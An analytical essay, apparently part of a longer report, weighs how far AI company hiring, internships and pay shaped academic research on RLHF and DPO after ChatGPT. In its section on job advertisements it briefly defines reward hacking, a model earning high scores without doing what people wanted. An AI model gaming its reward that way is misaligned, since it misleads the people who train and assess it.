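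These companies had put back two parts that DPO removed, the reward model and the generation of new answers. Meta kept a reward model too, and used it to choose the best of 10 to 30 answers as examples for the supervised stage. It also changed the DPO loss, because the original version sometimes made the language model repeat itself or stop abruptly. The companies had adopted DPO's central idea but rebuilt the procedure around it, so an academic who spent 2024 refining DPO on a fixed dataset was working on a somewhat different problem from theirs.

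All of these examples come from companies that publish their training methods. OpenAI sells DPO fine-tuning to customers, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used that service to train a version of GPT-4.1 mini, but this does not show that OpenAI trains its own chatbots with DPO.

Universities also built on methods from companies. OpenAI introduced PPO in 2017, and DPO maximizes the same quantity as OpenAI's RLHF. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed GRPO, which Mistral used for the reasoning versions of Ministral 3. DPO is best described as a university's improvement on a company's procedure, and other companies then adapted DPO in turn.

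Companies hired some of the inventors as well. The computer science bibliography DBLP lists the DPO author Eric Mitchell as a co-author of OpenAI's 2024 safety document for its o1 model. Another DPO author, Archit Sharma, joined Google DeepMind in September 2024 to work on post-training its Gemini models, according to a profile on the recruitment site Stackforce, which is a weak source. Yann Dubois, who led the work on a version of the automatic chatbot test AlpacaEval that corrects for a bias towards long answers, joined OpenAI after a doctorate at Stanford. Later academic papers, such as *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), cite that work.

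Researchers were already moving between universities and companies before the surge. Stanford HAI's short biography *John Schulman* describes how he worked on robotics and reinforcement learning during his doctorate at Berkeley, then co-founded OpenAI and led the creation of ChatGPT.

If companies hired these people because of research they had already done, that is selection, but a few well-known names are not enough to show how often it happened. Companies' adoption of academic methods shows where the methods came from, but not why their inventors chose the subject. From early 2024, it may even have strengthened company influence, since a student who read the Mixtral or Llama 3 report would have learned that employers used DPO.

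### What each version predicts

If academics had their own reasons for studying preference alignment, research on it should have grown about as fast at universities with few company ties as at those with many. Companies' falling share of language-model papers and the rise of Asian universities in 2023 suggest that it did, although universities in Beijing or Singapore may also have close ties to companies. Testing this would require counting each university's ties and adjusting for differences in computing power, which could slow growth at poorer universities even if their researchers were just as interested.

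The same view predicts that researchers chose the topic before they acquired the tie. Comparing the dates of a researcher's first preference paper and first company affiliation can be misleading, because the affiliation may have had nothing to do with preference training. Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper, both had earlier company ties. Sharma had been a resident researcher at Google Brain before starting at Stanford, according to Imbue's *Archit Sharma, Stanford* (2022). Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Eric Mitchell* mentions an internship at Google and a job at Samsung, where Mitchell worked on controlling household robots. A comparison of dates would count both researchers against the academic case, although neither account connects the earlier jobs with preference training.

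Imbue's podcast of November 17, 2022, released thirteen days before ChatGPT, described Sharma's recent work as getting robots to learn without human intervention. Six months later Sharma was a lead author of the DPO paper. This timing would fit a reinforcement learning researcher becoming interested in ChatGPT, but also one noticing where the jobs would be.

A fair test would count only company ties that could have affected a researcher's choice of topic, such as an internship on post-training or a grant for work on preferences. Even then, a student may choose a topic to help get an internship or grant later, so papers that came before such ties would count only against the stronger claim that the ties themselves led researchers to the topic.

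If methods moved from universities to companies, they should appear in universities before companies use them. DPO fits this pattern, but PPO and GRPO do not. The test also favors universities, because academics publish quickly and companies can use a method for years without announcing it, so a university may be the first to publish a method that a company already uses. A fair count would have to start with all the methods in companies' reports and trace each one back to its origin, because starting with famous university papers would favor university successes.

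### Where the interest came from

Someone who argues that companies influenced the research can accept that academics found the subject interesting and still ask why they found it interesting in 2023. Goldberg's puzzle arose from the release of ChatGPT, and he credits a talk by Schulman, then at OpenAI, for the argument that settled it. Zeng and colleagues open by saying that language models have "taken the world by storm", and they say that alignment has grown in importance since its success in those models. In the abstract of an MIT talk also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Mitchell describes a "phase shift" in public interest, private investment and research priorities after the release of ChatGPT. If all three changed together, an academic would have struggled to say which of them made the topic seem worthwhile.

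The older mathematics does not show that academics would have studied the subject anyway. Bradley and Terry published their formula in 1952, and the theory of dueling bandits also predates ChatGPT. Academics could have followed up the connection for years, so it cannot explain why so many did so in 2023. Their dependence on companies cannot explain the timing either, because it was also long-standing.

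Some academics may also have taken up alignment because it was fashionable. In the interviews by Goldblum and colleagues, Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University complained of a "herd mentality" in research and said that chasing topical subjects brings short-term attention. His example was generative adversarial networks, an earlier method for producing images. A company's product can start such a trend, but each new paper then gives other academics a reason to join, whether or not anyone is hiring.

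OpenAI did make preference training prominent, as the demand side argues, but making a topic prominent is different from needing staff to work on it. An economist can study a bank failure without wanting a job in banking. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT and no rival had hired anybody, Goldberg would still have had his puzzle and the Stanford group could still have simplified RLHF. Companies would then have caused part of the surge through their products, but not through jobs, internships, compute or start-ups.

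One way to separate the effect of prominence from that of company demand would be to compare preference alignment with a subject that ChatGPT made about as prominent and that costs about as much to study, but that AI companies had less need to hire for. The detection of machine-written essays might be such a subject. If academic work on both grew at the same rate, prominence was probably enough to explain the growth. If preference alignment grew much faster, and fastest among students about to look for jobs, company demand would be the more likely cause.

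## Whether RLHF experience helped people get hired, and when

Jobs could have drawn students towards preference alignment only if employers valued experience of it and students learned this early enough to change what they worked on. Job advertisements show fairly clearly what employers valued, but they are much less useful for showing when the demand arose, because the dated ones are from 2025 and 2026.

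### What employers meant by RLHF experience

Some of the work involves preference data. In a now-closed advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Core Model (Post-training)*, OpenAI wanted someone to run campaigns to collect human data in step with its development of new RLHF algorithms. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Research* job is on the team that builds the systems for gathering human feedback.

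Other jobs focus on the reward model. Anthropic wanted applicants for its *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models* job to have a record of research on reward models, RLHF or a closely related area. The duties include finding ways to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people wanted, and using language models to grade answers against written criteria.

Running reinforcement learning at full scale requires different skills. A company using the InstructGPT recipe has to keep at least three models (the chatbot, its frozen copy and the reward model) working together across many processors, any of which can fail. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Post Training Infrastructure* lists sample projects such as finding out why a tenth of experiments fail on a new cluster and fixing a 30% slowdown in the RLHF code. Anthropic's advertisement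 for a *Machine Learning Systems Engineer, RL Engineering* lists similar projects, including one on training runs that slow down after a certain number of steps. Anthropic also wanted its *Research Engineer, Reward Models Training* to be able to keep long runs going through hardware failures. A student with four graphics processors would rarely encounter these problems.

Finally, RLHF work requires checking whether the training worked. OpenAI's job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, ChatGPT RLHF* (2025) includes building tests that predict how a change to the model will affect the product.

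Several employers also wanted published papers. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, named the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL, EMNLP and CVPR in its advertisement *Machine Learning Research Scientist / Research Engineer, Post-Training*. Google DeepMind's advertisement *Research Scientist, Model Collaborativity*, with a deadline in December 2025, lists a strong record at such conferences and familiarity with learning from human feedback. In June 2026, Google (2026) required at least one scientific publication for a job on the safety post-training of its Gemini models. For jobs like these, a student's conference paper on reward models would have been both a publication and evidence of relevant experience.

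Companies also wanted RLHF experience for work beyond chatbots. Apple's job posting for a *Natural Language Generative Modeling Research Engineer* describes experience in reinforcement and human preference learning as essential, and OpenAI looked for people with experience in RLHF, reward models, preference optimization or post-training to work on consumer devices.

But some job postings did not require papers on preferences. Anthropic wrote in *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* that strong candidates did not need academic research experience or publications. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* calls for research experience but does not mention RLHF. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning* and Google's *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning, DeepMind*, the latter posted in July 2026, both require peer-reviewed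 work on reinforcement learning and list preference-based learning as a bonus.

| Job | Background wanted | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, post-training researcher | Ideally, papers at major conferences | $220,000–325,000 |
| Anthropic, senior reward-model scientist | Research on reward models or RLHF; papers a plus | $340,000–425,000 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT RLHF | PhD or equivalent; two years in RL, RLHF or large-scale machine learning | $295,000–530,000 |
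| OpenAI, post-training infrastructure | Machine-learning engineering; no research needed | $210,000–325,000 |
| Anthropic, reward-model engineer | Large-scale machine-learning systems | $350,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic, reinforcement learning engineer | Industry research experience; no papers needed | $500,000–850,000 |
| Anthropic, reinforcement learning systems engineer | Four years of software engineering | $500,000–1,120,000 |

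Most of these advertisements are undated and pay rose over the period, so small differences in pay mean little. But Anthropic's two best-paid jobs in the table were engineering jobs that didn't require a publication record. If students wrote preference papers only to maximize their salaries, many would have done better to learn how to run large clusters, though few universities had them.

The advertisements also appeared too late to explain how the surge began. OpenAI's advertisement for a ChatGPT RLHF job dates from April 2025, when academics had been writing many preference papers for well over a year. By then, an employer could ask for published work on reward models partly because many candidates had some.

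### Lambert's job search in October 2023

The best dated evidence on early demand comes from Nathan Lambert, who later wrote a textbook on RLHF. In the first eight months of 2023, Lambert set up an RLHF pipeline at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and then looked for a new job. He described the search that October in *The AI research job market shit show (and my experience)*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects.

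Lambert wanted to keep working on RLHF and writing in public. He received offers from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, and Mosaic, a start-up that Databricks had just bought. Scale AI and the start-up Contextual AI made verbal offers. Meta's Llama team and Cohere's research lab rejected him after interviews, and he withdrew from Google DeepMind, which he said was hiring for RLHF "all over the place". Many of the employers were trying to build their first team to run an RLHF pipeline. Lambert thought that still quite few people had run one, and expected that to change within six months.

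Even then, demand for RLHF experience varied by company. Lambert believed OpenAI had so many RLHF experts that it did not need him. Anthropic seemed to be hiring few researchers and to be content with the RLHF tools it had. The shortage was worst at companies trying to catch up.

Lambert also reported that pay for new PhDs had topped out at $500,000–600,000 before ChatGPT and had reached about $850,000 "for the absolute best". He wrote that everyone else's pay rose too, as long as they would express "a vague interest in GenAI", which makes it hard to attribute the raise to RLHF in particular. The interviews also weaken the case for RLHF, because students could prepare for most of the questions without any experience of reward models. They mostly covered how a language model's attention mechanism works, how to train on several processors and how to estimate memory use.

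Lambert was well placed to know which companies were recruiting for RLHF, and his account shows that several were by autumn 2023. But it is poor evidence of how much RLHF experience helped ordinary students in the job market. He already had a doctorate, months of practical experience and a popular newsletter, and Contextual AI offered him a role that was partly science communication. He had also looked specifically for RLHF work, so he naturally found a lot of it. His pay figures are for the top of the market, and he does not say how many offers they are based on.

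His predictions were less reliable than his observations. He expected submissions to the main machine-learning conferences to slow down or fall as companies published less, but submissions to ICLR grew sharply in both of the next two years.

In the same post, Lambert noted that the number of RLHF preprints had "increased a lot since August". Although the post is almost entirely about jobs and money, he linked the increase to research ideas prompted by ChatGPT and to the new graduate students arriving that autumn. He thought universities could no longer afford to train important base models but had plenty of room to contribute in post-training, where experiments were affordable.

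### Pay surveys and counts of job advertisements

Rora, a company run by Brian Liou that coaches researchers in salary negotiation, reported pay figures six months before Lambert did. *Rora 2023 Salary Negotiation Report for AI Researchers* (Liou, 2023), dated April 10, draws on negotiations for more than 610 new PhDs. It lists final yearly packages of $865,000 at OpenAI, $855,000 at Anthropic, $695,000 at Google Brain, $556,000 at Meta's research lab and $515,000 at DeepMind. The two accounts may not be independent, because Lambert linked to pay data from earlier in the year and his top figure is very close to Rora's for OpenAI and Anthropic.

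If Liou's figures are right, companies were making very high offers within about four months of ChatGPT's release, and perhaps before it, since Rora had been coaching PhDs for five years and the report does not date individual offers. The report calls a background in large language models "a hot new skill set" but never mentions RLHF. Its list of the areas in highest demand includes computer vision, robotics, language processing, biology and neuroscience. Tesla, which was not selling a chatbot, ranked fourth in pay at $780,000. Pay depended heavily on the employer. Hugging Face, where Lambert had been running RLHF, paid $238,000, and Ai2, where he went next, paid $350,000.

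Top pay is also a poor guide to what most graduates could expect. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that yearly pay runs from about $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers to more than $30 million for a few stars. It explains the gap with the economist Sherwin Rosen's idea that a small difference in ability leads to a large difference in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly weaker people cannot replace that person. This applies to AI companies because a single improvement can reach almost a billion users, and because limited computing power forces companies to choose which experiments to run, so they need people who choose well. Epoch AI adds that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies have not run. A university student can't gain that kind of knowledge by publishing on DPO.

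Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) puts the average pay of an American computer science professor at $113,000 and that of an AI research scientist at Meta at $335,000. At those averages, a doctoral student could earn about three times as much by choosing industry over academia, but industry paid more long before ChatGPT, and in many subjects besides preference learning.

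Ideally, somebody would have counted the advertisements that mention RLHF, month by month from early 2022. The data for such a count probably exist. The labor-market firm Lightcast collects advertisements from thousands of job boards and extracts the skills each one lists, as Atlanta Fed (2024) explains in a study of demand for AI skills. The published counts use much broader categories:

- Lightcast's *The Generative AI Job Market* reports that advertisements for generative AI engineers grew sevenfold from 2022 to 2024.
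- edX cites Lightcast data from August 2025 with 7,563 advertisements a month for large language modeling, up 98% in a year, against 120,682 for artificial intelligence of any kind.
- Magrini, in *Emerging skills in AI jobs*, compared January 2022 with April 2026 and found that many of the skills that had risen most were not technical at all. Demand for "trustworthiness" grew by over 6,000%.

These figures show that employers wanted far more people who could work with language models, but they don't separate engineers who train reward models from those who add chatbots to bank websites. Definitions of an AI job also vary: the Atlanta Fed used a list of 173 skills, Lightcast elsewhere mentions more than 350, and Magrini used over 400. Lightcast's *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* warns that employers may not know what to ask for, use buzzwords, or leave out skills they take for granted.

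Even a complete count of RLHF job advertisements would miss much of the hiring, because one advertisement can fill many jobs and some people are hired without answering one. Lambert later wrote that he had found two recent recruits to Ai2 through a blog and a cold email.

### Where new AI PhDs went

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that companies took a shrinking share of new AI PhDs after ChatGPT, even if their demand for AI researchers jumped. Its figures cover graduates in the United States and Canada and come from the Taulbee Survey, a yearly census of computing departments.

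| New AI PhDs | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into industry | 195 | 280 | 278 | 288 |
| Into academia | 84 | 79 | 103 | 145 |
| Industry's share, including government jobs in the total | 69% | 77% | 72% | 65% |

The big increase in company hiring came in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year. Over the next two years companies took on eight more graduates a year, although universities produced eighty more. The number of recruits stayed flat while industry's share fell by twelve points, though the report's summary describes the share as flat. Fortune (2025) correctly called the 70% of graduates who took private-sector jobs in 2023 a huge increase on two decades earlier, but that comparison leaves out the recent fall.

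The numbers are small because the survey counts only graduates whose departments classify them as AI specialists. Fortune counted 4,854 American PhDs in 2022 with mathematics or computer science degrees relevant to AI, more than ten times the survey's count.

Lambert wrote in October 2023 that jobs in generative AI and language models were plentiful and "everything else is on ice". Companies may have hired about the same number of new PhDs as before but chosen more of them for language-model skills, which could explain how pay soared while hiring stayed flat. Such a shift would have given students a stronger reason to change topic, since 22% more graduates were competing for 3% more company jobs. This is a guess, because the survey does not record whether the people companies hired had worked on preferences, on language models in general or on something else.

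Industry hiring appears to have recovered since. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which runs the Taulbee Survey, followed 63 departments from 2020 to 2025. The share of those departments' computing PhDs who went to companies, in all areas and not only AI, fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Preference papers multiplied even as the share was falling.

### How quickly a student could respond

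Suppose Ana, the student from the earlier example, was working on robot grasping when ChatGPT came out. If she already knew reinforcement learning, she might need one to three months to learn the new methods, and another three to six to run experiments and write a paper. Her first preprint would appear four to nine months after whatever made her switch. These are rough assumptions, but the DPO paper fits them. It came out six months after ChatGPT, and its lead author had been working on robots.

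The expected date of the preprint depends on what prompted Ana to switch:

| What prompted the switch | When | First preprint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT itself | December 2022 | April–September 2023 |
| Liou's report of very high pay | April 2023 | August 2023–January 2024 |
| Lambert's account of RLHF hiring | October 2023 | February–July 2024 |

Lambert noticed the rise in preprints from August 2023. Students who reacted to ChatGPT had ample time to write papers by then. Those who reacted to Liou's report would barely have had time, and anyone who learned about RLHF jobs from Lambert would have started too late.

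This test is weak because students could have heard about jobs before newsletters reported them. Lambert was building an RLHF pipeline at Hugging Face from January 2023, and a student with a friend there could have heard about it at once. Her preprint would be due between May and October, almost the same months as for a student who was simply curious. Students could also have guessed that rivals would copy ChatGPT and need staff. The effects of job prospects and curiosity differ in timing only by how long news of the jobs took to spread, which was a few months at most. The time needed to write a paper varies by about five months, so even exact monthly counts of preprints could not separate the two explanations in 2023.

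The calculation is more useful for ruling out one version of the jobs explanation, in which students copied classmates whose RLHF papers had got them hired. Ana might post her preprint in late 2023, publish it at a conference in mid-2024 and get a company job that autumn. A younger student who followed her example would post a preprint between early and mid-2025. By then much of the field had moved on to reasoning models and rewards that a computer can check. Hires like hers could have helped sustain interest late in the boom, but they came too late to start it or to explain most of the growth in 2024.

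Most of the people companies hired for RLHF in 2023 must already have had relevant skills. CRA attributes the record number of computer science doctorates in 2025 to large intakes between 2020 and 2022, which implies that a doctorate takes roughly three to five years. A student who graduated in the summer of 2023 had therefore started well before ChatGPT came out, and had only a few months afterward to add RLHF to a nearly finished thesis. If the job market steered students toward RLHF, it would have been those with a year or more left.

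New students respond even more slowly. International applications to doctoral programs in the departments CRA followed rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and domestic applications rose from 4,444 to 6,419. The prospect of AI jobs may have contributed. But the number of new computer science doctoral students peaked at 1,714 in 2021 and was 1,446 in 2025, so the rise in applications did not bring in more researchers. A supervisor with more applicants per place could favor those who already had a preference paper, which would give undergraduates a reason to write one. That incentive would come from competition for university places, and only indirectly from companies.

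The end of the RLHF boom gives a slightly better test than its beginning of whether academics chose topics to please employers. If they did, they should have left RLHF when employers stopped wanting it. RLHF had already lost its lead among popular reinforcement learning papers by the start of 2025, but OpenAI was still recruiting for ChatGPT RLHF on April 22 of that year. On May 28 it posted *Research Scientist, Science of Post Training* (2025), a job on a team responsible for "advancing the frontier of RLHF". Academics seem to have been turning to a newer subject while a leading employer was still hiring for RLHF.

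A defender of the jobs explanation could answer that companies were also hiring for the newer subject, and paying more, so students might have moved for the money. Anthropic offered up to $850,000 to reinforcement learning engineers, who work on coding, computer use and mathematical reasoning, while OpenAI offered at most $530,000 for its ChatGPT RLHF job. That answer is fair, but it makes the explanation very hard to refute, because almost any move towards a topic the companies were working on would count as a response to jobs.

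### Post-training jobs by 2026

Lambert had predicted that the standard for using RLHF would rise, and it did, though he was wrong if he also thought the shortage would soon end. In *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs*, an Interconnects post written after October 2025, he was looking for one engineer and one researcher for Ai2's post-training team. He wrote that post-training recipes had become very complicated and that finishing them for Ai2's last two families of open models had been very hard on the team. Companies had not become much more open about their methods, so Ai2 still had to hire people and work the methods out for itself. In 2023 it was unusual to have run RLHF. By the time of this post, thousands of students could run DPO on an open model, but few people could get many stages of training to work together on a large one.

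Fortune (2026) reported in March that the fiercest competition was over fewer than 1,000 scientists able to build the most advanced language models. It also reported that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Meta had offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. The group of scientists includes people who design and train base models, so its size does not measure the supply of post-training specialists.

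Lambert now told doctoral students who did not want to become professors that there was "little reason" to finish the degree if they had an offer to do modeling research at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini team. Such jobs could reduce the number of academic papers on preferences, because students who accept them leave the university and usually join companies that publish little about how they train their models. Hiring can therefore encourage students to take up a subject and then remove the most successful of them from academic research on it.

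Lambert was much less encouraging about junior engineers. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software largely on their own, let an experienced engineer add features so fast that judgment about which ones to build became more valuable. He thought a junior engineer without exceptional drive was almost replaceable by these agents, or soon would be. The *AI Index* describes a similar split in the wider market, where employment of the youngest software developers has fallen since 2024 even as AI hiring overall has grown. Computer science enrollment at American four-year universities fell 11% between 2024 and 2025, while AI-related graduate programs kept growing.

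Lambert thought the job market was easier for junior researchers because universities still gave them time to learn. He considered being a middle author on too many papers a small but clear mark against a junior researcher, and preferred candidates who had studied one thing in depth. He also recommended writing an excellent blog post or contributing code to open projects, though most people lacked the hardware to contribute code. Google's job advertisements still required publications in the summer of 2026. But academics had published so much on preferences over the previous three years that another minor contribution did less to distinguish a candidate than it would have in 2023.

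## Whether internships and joint papers changed what students studied

If companies directly changed what students studied, the effect is most likely to show up in internships. Interns already work on what a company wants, usually beside its staff and on its computers, while students who hope for a company job have to guess what employers will want by graduation. Many internships also lead to a joint paper, which leaves a public record.

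### How a research internship works

The company normally chooses what an intern studies. Meta's *Research Scientist Intern, Llama Language Post-Training (PhD)* was a 12-to-24-week job on the team that post-trained the company's Llama models, and the duties included developing algorithms and data to align them better. Applicants could tell the subject from the job title. Microsoft Research Asia's *Research Intern for LLM Reasoning* was an equally specific job, with a group in Beijing. It required a stay of at least three months and written consent from the student's academic adviser, so professors had a chance to object.

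Google seems to have allowed students more freedom, at least for a time. In its advertisement for *Student Researcher* (2024), Google described the topics as tending to be "open-ended". Its 2026 advertisement, copied on the job board Hirebase, offers work on "research projects aligned to company priorities". Two advertisements are weak evidence of a change in policy, though the later one makes clear that the company sets the direction. Google considers applicants to Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* for all relevant positions across its AI teams, so a student who hopes to work on robots could receive an offer to work on reward models.

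The company also supplies the computers, the unreleased models and any private data. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) lists large private datasets and expensive materials among what academics can gain from such collaborations, while companies get access to possible future employees. Meta paid its post-training interns $7,500 to $11,333 a month, so even a student with no interest in alignment had a reason to apply.

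Publication needs the company's approval. Meta listed sharing results among its interns' duties, but other companies have become stricter. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Rules like these distort the public record, because an intern who spends a summer on something valuable may be unable to publish it, and the joint papers that do appear will tend to be about methods the company can share without losing a competitive advantage.

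Students return to university with new skills and contacts, and often with unfinished work. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research*, a 2019 report, observes that internships often shift students' attention away from their doctoral research, and that some students extend their stay to finish their internship work. A three-month limit helps professors contain the disruption. Whether students continue the new topic at university depends partly on whether they can study it without the company's equipment. From late 2023, DPO made it unusually easy to continue work on preference training at a university.

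### Three preference papers with company ties

Doctoral theses, unlike most papers, sometimes record who thought of what. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Tomasz Korbak's thesis at the University of Sussex, does this. One of Korbak's two supervisors was Anil Seth, a neuroscientist known for research on consciousness. Korbak describes an internship with Hady Elsahar, Germán Kruszewski and Marc Dymetman as "a pivotal moment" and dates half of the thesis material to it. The code is in a repository of Naver, a South Korean internet company.

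Korbak's two papers with these researchers are about distribution matching, in which a researcher specifies how often an ideal model would give each answer and trains the real model to approximate those frequencies. RLHF is a special case because its objective defines one such ideal model, the $\pi^*$ from which DPO starts. Distribution matching also allows other ideal models.

The internship may have steered Korbak's research, since it produced half of a thesis on alignment. But Korbak proposed the initial idea for one of the two papers and chose the direction of the other jointly with three co-authors. It is also unclear from the thesis what Korbak would have studied without the internship. The later rush to hire RLHF specialists cannot have prompted either paper, because both appeared at 2022 conferences and were written before ChatGPT came out.

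*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) presents a variant of DPO. Ordinary DPO uses every token of the winning and losing answers, whereas this method trains only on the tokens with the largest differences in log-probability, which reduces the computing needed. The acknowledgments list an academic adviser's guidance and an unnamed company's resources during an internship, but not who suggested the project. A university student with a few processors could have thought of the same method and tested it on a small model, so the company may have contributed the whole idea, only faster computers, or something in between.

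Other joint papers carry no internship label at all. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, extended preference training from pairs of answers to longer rankings. The first author had a student address at Peking University, and five of the seven authors worked at Alibaba, which hosts the code. For three answers ranked from best to worst, the method makes the following quantity as large as possible:

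$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the answer in place $k$. The first fraction compares the best answer with all three, and the second compares the runner-up with the two that remain. If the scores are equal, the product is 1/6, because there are six possible orders. With only two answers, the formula has the same form as the one for comparisons in RLHF. After deriving the method, Song and colleagues were surprised to find that it resembled the Plackett–Luce model, a classic way of combining rankings, so the older mathematics was evidently not what drew them to the subject.

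In their tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, the method beat DPO on pairs of answers, with an average reward score of 55.4 against 52.8. When they added a third answer written by a small open model, DPO was slightly ahead. A year later, Alibaba's report on Qwen2 described training with DPO. Alibaba's involvement in a new method evidently didn't commit the company to using it in its main product.

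The paper came out in June 2023, a month after DPO. Alibaba's staff may have brought the student into the project, or the student may have already been interested in RLHF and approached them.

### Company ties before ChatGPT

Internships were already common when RLHF was still a specialist topic. For *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) randomly chose one author from each paper at ACL 2022, the main language-technology conference, held six months before ChatGPT's release. They searched for these people's CVs and personal webpages and found data on 681 of them, about 37% of whom were students.

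| ACL 2022 authors with information online | US | China | Europe | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with a company internship or scholarship | 81% | 75% | 65% | 74% |
| Faculty with company funding | 72% | 69% | 38% | 66% |

These figures are fairly noisy. When another researcher repeated the search for 20 of the authors, the two researchers agreed only 71% of the time on whether a person had held an internship, mostly because one of them had missed something. People who put a CV online may also differ from those who don't. The students had all published at a leading conference, so they probably had more internships than doctoral students in general.

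Even so, three-quarters of these students already had this tie in 2022, so it could not have become much more common. If internships helped start the surge, it was probably because companies gave their interns different work. A company with ten interns on machine translation in 2021 could put ten on reward models in 2023 without increasing the number of interns. The 74% figure is too early to be evidence of steering, but it means companies already had a way to redirect students quickly once they wanted to.

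Summer internships could not have started the surge in RLHF preprints in the United States. A student who worked on RLHF from June to September 2023 would probably have posted a preprint that autumn or winter, but Lambert noticed the rise from August. The timing of summer internships fits the many DPO variants of 2024 much better. In China, where students can join companies throughout the year, the delay could have been shorter, as the Alibaba paper suggests.

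### What happened to the topic in 2023

*Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of the first months after ChatGPT. Movva and colleagues started with 418,000 computer science and statistics preprints posted between January 2018 and September 7, 2023, and kept the 16,979 whose title or abstract contained one of twelve terms, such as "language model", "BERT" or "ChatGPT". In a hand check of 169 of these, 91% were definitely about language models.

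Movva and colleagues sorted the papers with software that converts each abstract into numbers representing its meaning, and grouped similar abstracts into 40 topics. They used GPT-4 to draft a name for each topic, then corrected the names after reading samples. They identified institutions from the email addresses in the papers, and classified 280 as academic and 41 as companies.

The share of language-model papers on the topic "Human Feedback & Interaction" rose from 0.7% in 2018–2022 to 2.8% in 2023, the third-largest increase among the 40 topics. The topic had 247 papers in all, which works out to roughly 70 in the first five years and 175 in the next eight months. This is good evidence that the subject grew faster than language-model research as a whole. The size of the increase is less certain because the topic includes some general work on how people interact with language systems.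 The earlier share is also a five-year average, so the rise from 2022 alone was probably less than fourfold.

The share of papers on the societal implications of language models rose from 0.9% to 3.2%, or 3.7 times, even though AI companies had less need to hire for that subject. If ChatGPT's fame alone could cause that rise, it could also account for most of the growth in research on human feedback. The comparison is rough, though, because a paper on the ethics of ChatGPT needs no training run, so the same amount of interest could have drawn researchers to it more easily.

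Companies' share of the research fell at the same time. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together accounted for 19.3% of language-model papers before 2023 and 13.0% in 2023, with Google's share falling from 6.7% to 3.8%. The total number of papers had grown so much that these companies' monthly output was still above its 2018–2022 average, so it is safer to say that they published a smaller share than that they published less, as Movva and colleagues interpret it. The ten institutions that gained most were all academic institutions in Asia, and their combined share rose from 9.1% to 16.4%. The share of the ten leading American universities stayed at about 18%.

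Many of the people writing these papers were new to language technology. Half of first authors in 2023 had never co-authored a paper in the field, up from 41% in 2022. Among last authors, who are usually senior, the proportion rose from 29% to 39%. So professors changed subject as well as students, although the newcomers were most likely to write about vision, applications of ChatGPT or the natural sciences. Movva and colleagues do not report how many went into human feedback.

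### Why joint papers resembled company papers

Movva and colleagues also compared the topics of papers from companies alone, from universities alone and from both together. For each group, they ranked the 40 topics by how common they were relative to the average. They then used rank correlation to measure how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

| Groups compared | Rank correlation |
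|---|---|
| Joint and company-only papers | 0.66 |
| Joint and university-only papers | −0.87 |
| Company-only and university-only papers | −0.92 |

Joint papers and company papers both favored efficiency, translation and models that combine images with text. Both had relatively little on misinformation, bias or the inner workings of models. The negative correlations are partly a result of the method, which compares every group with the average of all papers. If joint and company papers contain more than the average amount of work on efficiency, university-only papers must contain less. The 0.66 correlation between joint and company papers is more informative, because nothing in the method forces them to resemble each other.

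Movva and colleagues find it natural that joint papers resemble company papers, since many come from doctoral interns and company priorities may carry more weight in such work. That would mean internships changed what students studied, but the same correlation would appear if companies chose interns who already worked on their topics. Suppose ten of 100 students study reward models, and a company takes ten interns who all write papers on reward models. If the company picked the ten who already studied them, the internships added no one to the topic. If it picked ten at random, on average one would already have studied reward models and nine would have switched, raising the total from ten to nineteen. The joint papers would look the same in both cases. The cases differ only in how many of the 90 students who stayed at university study reward models, and the correlation doesn't use that number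 in a way that would distinguish them.

Meta's advertisement suggests that the company often selected students who already worked on alignment. It preferred applicants who had trained and aligned language models and had published first-author papers at major conferences. An intern who met both preferences had probably chosen the field before arriving, though perhaps in the hope of getting such an internship. Meta was still advertising for a *Research Scientist Intern, AI Alignment* (2025) in October 2025, after much of the academic field had turned to reasoning, so students who wanted such an internship still had a reason to keep studying alignment.

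Earlier evidence from another field gives no clear answer either. *Understanding Teams and Productivity in Information Retrieval Research (2000-2018)*, a 2024 study of research on search engines and related systems, found that company and academic topics moved closer together in some years and further apart in others. It concluded that joint papers could push them in either direction. Joint research in that field combined academic work on algorithms with companies' tools and user data, which resembles a division of labor more than a company takeover of academic research.

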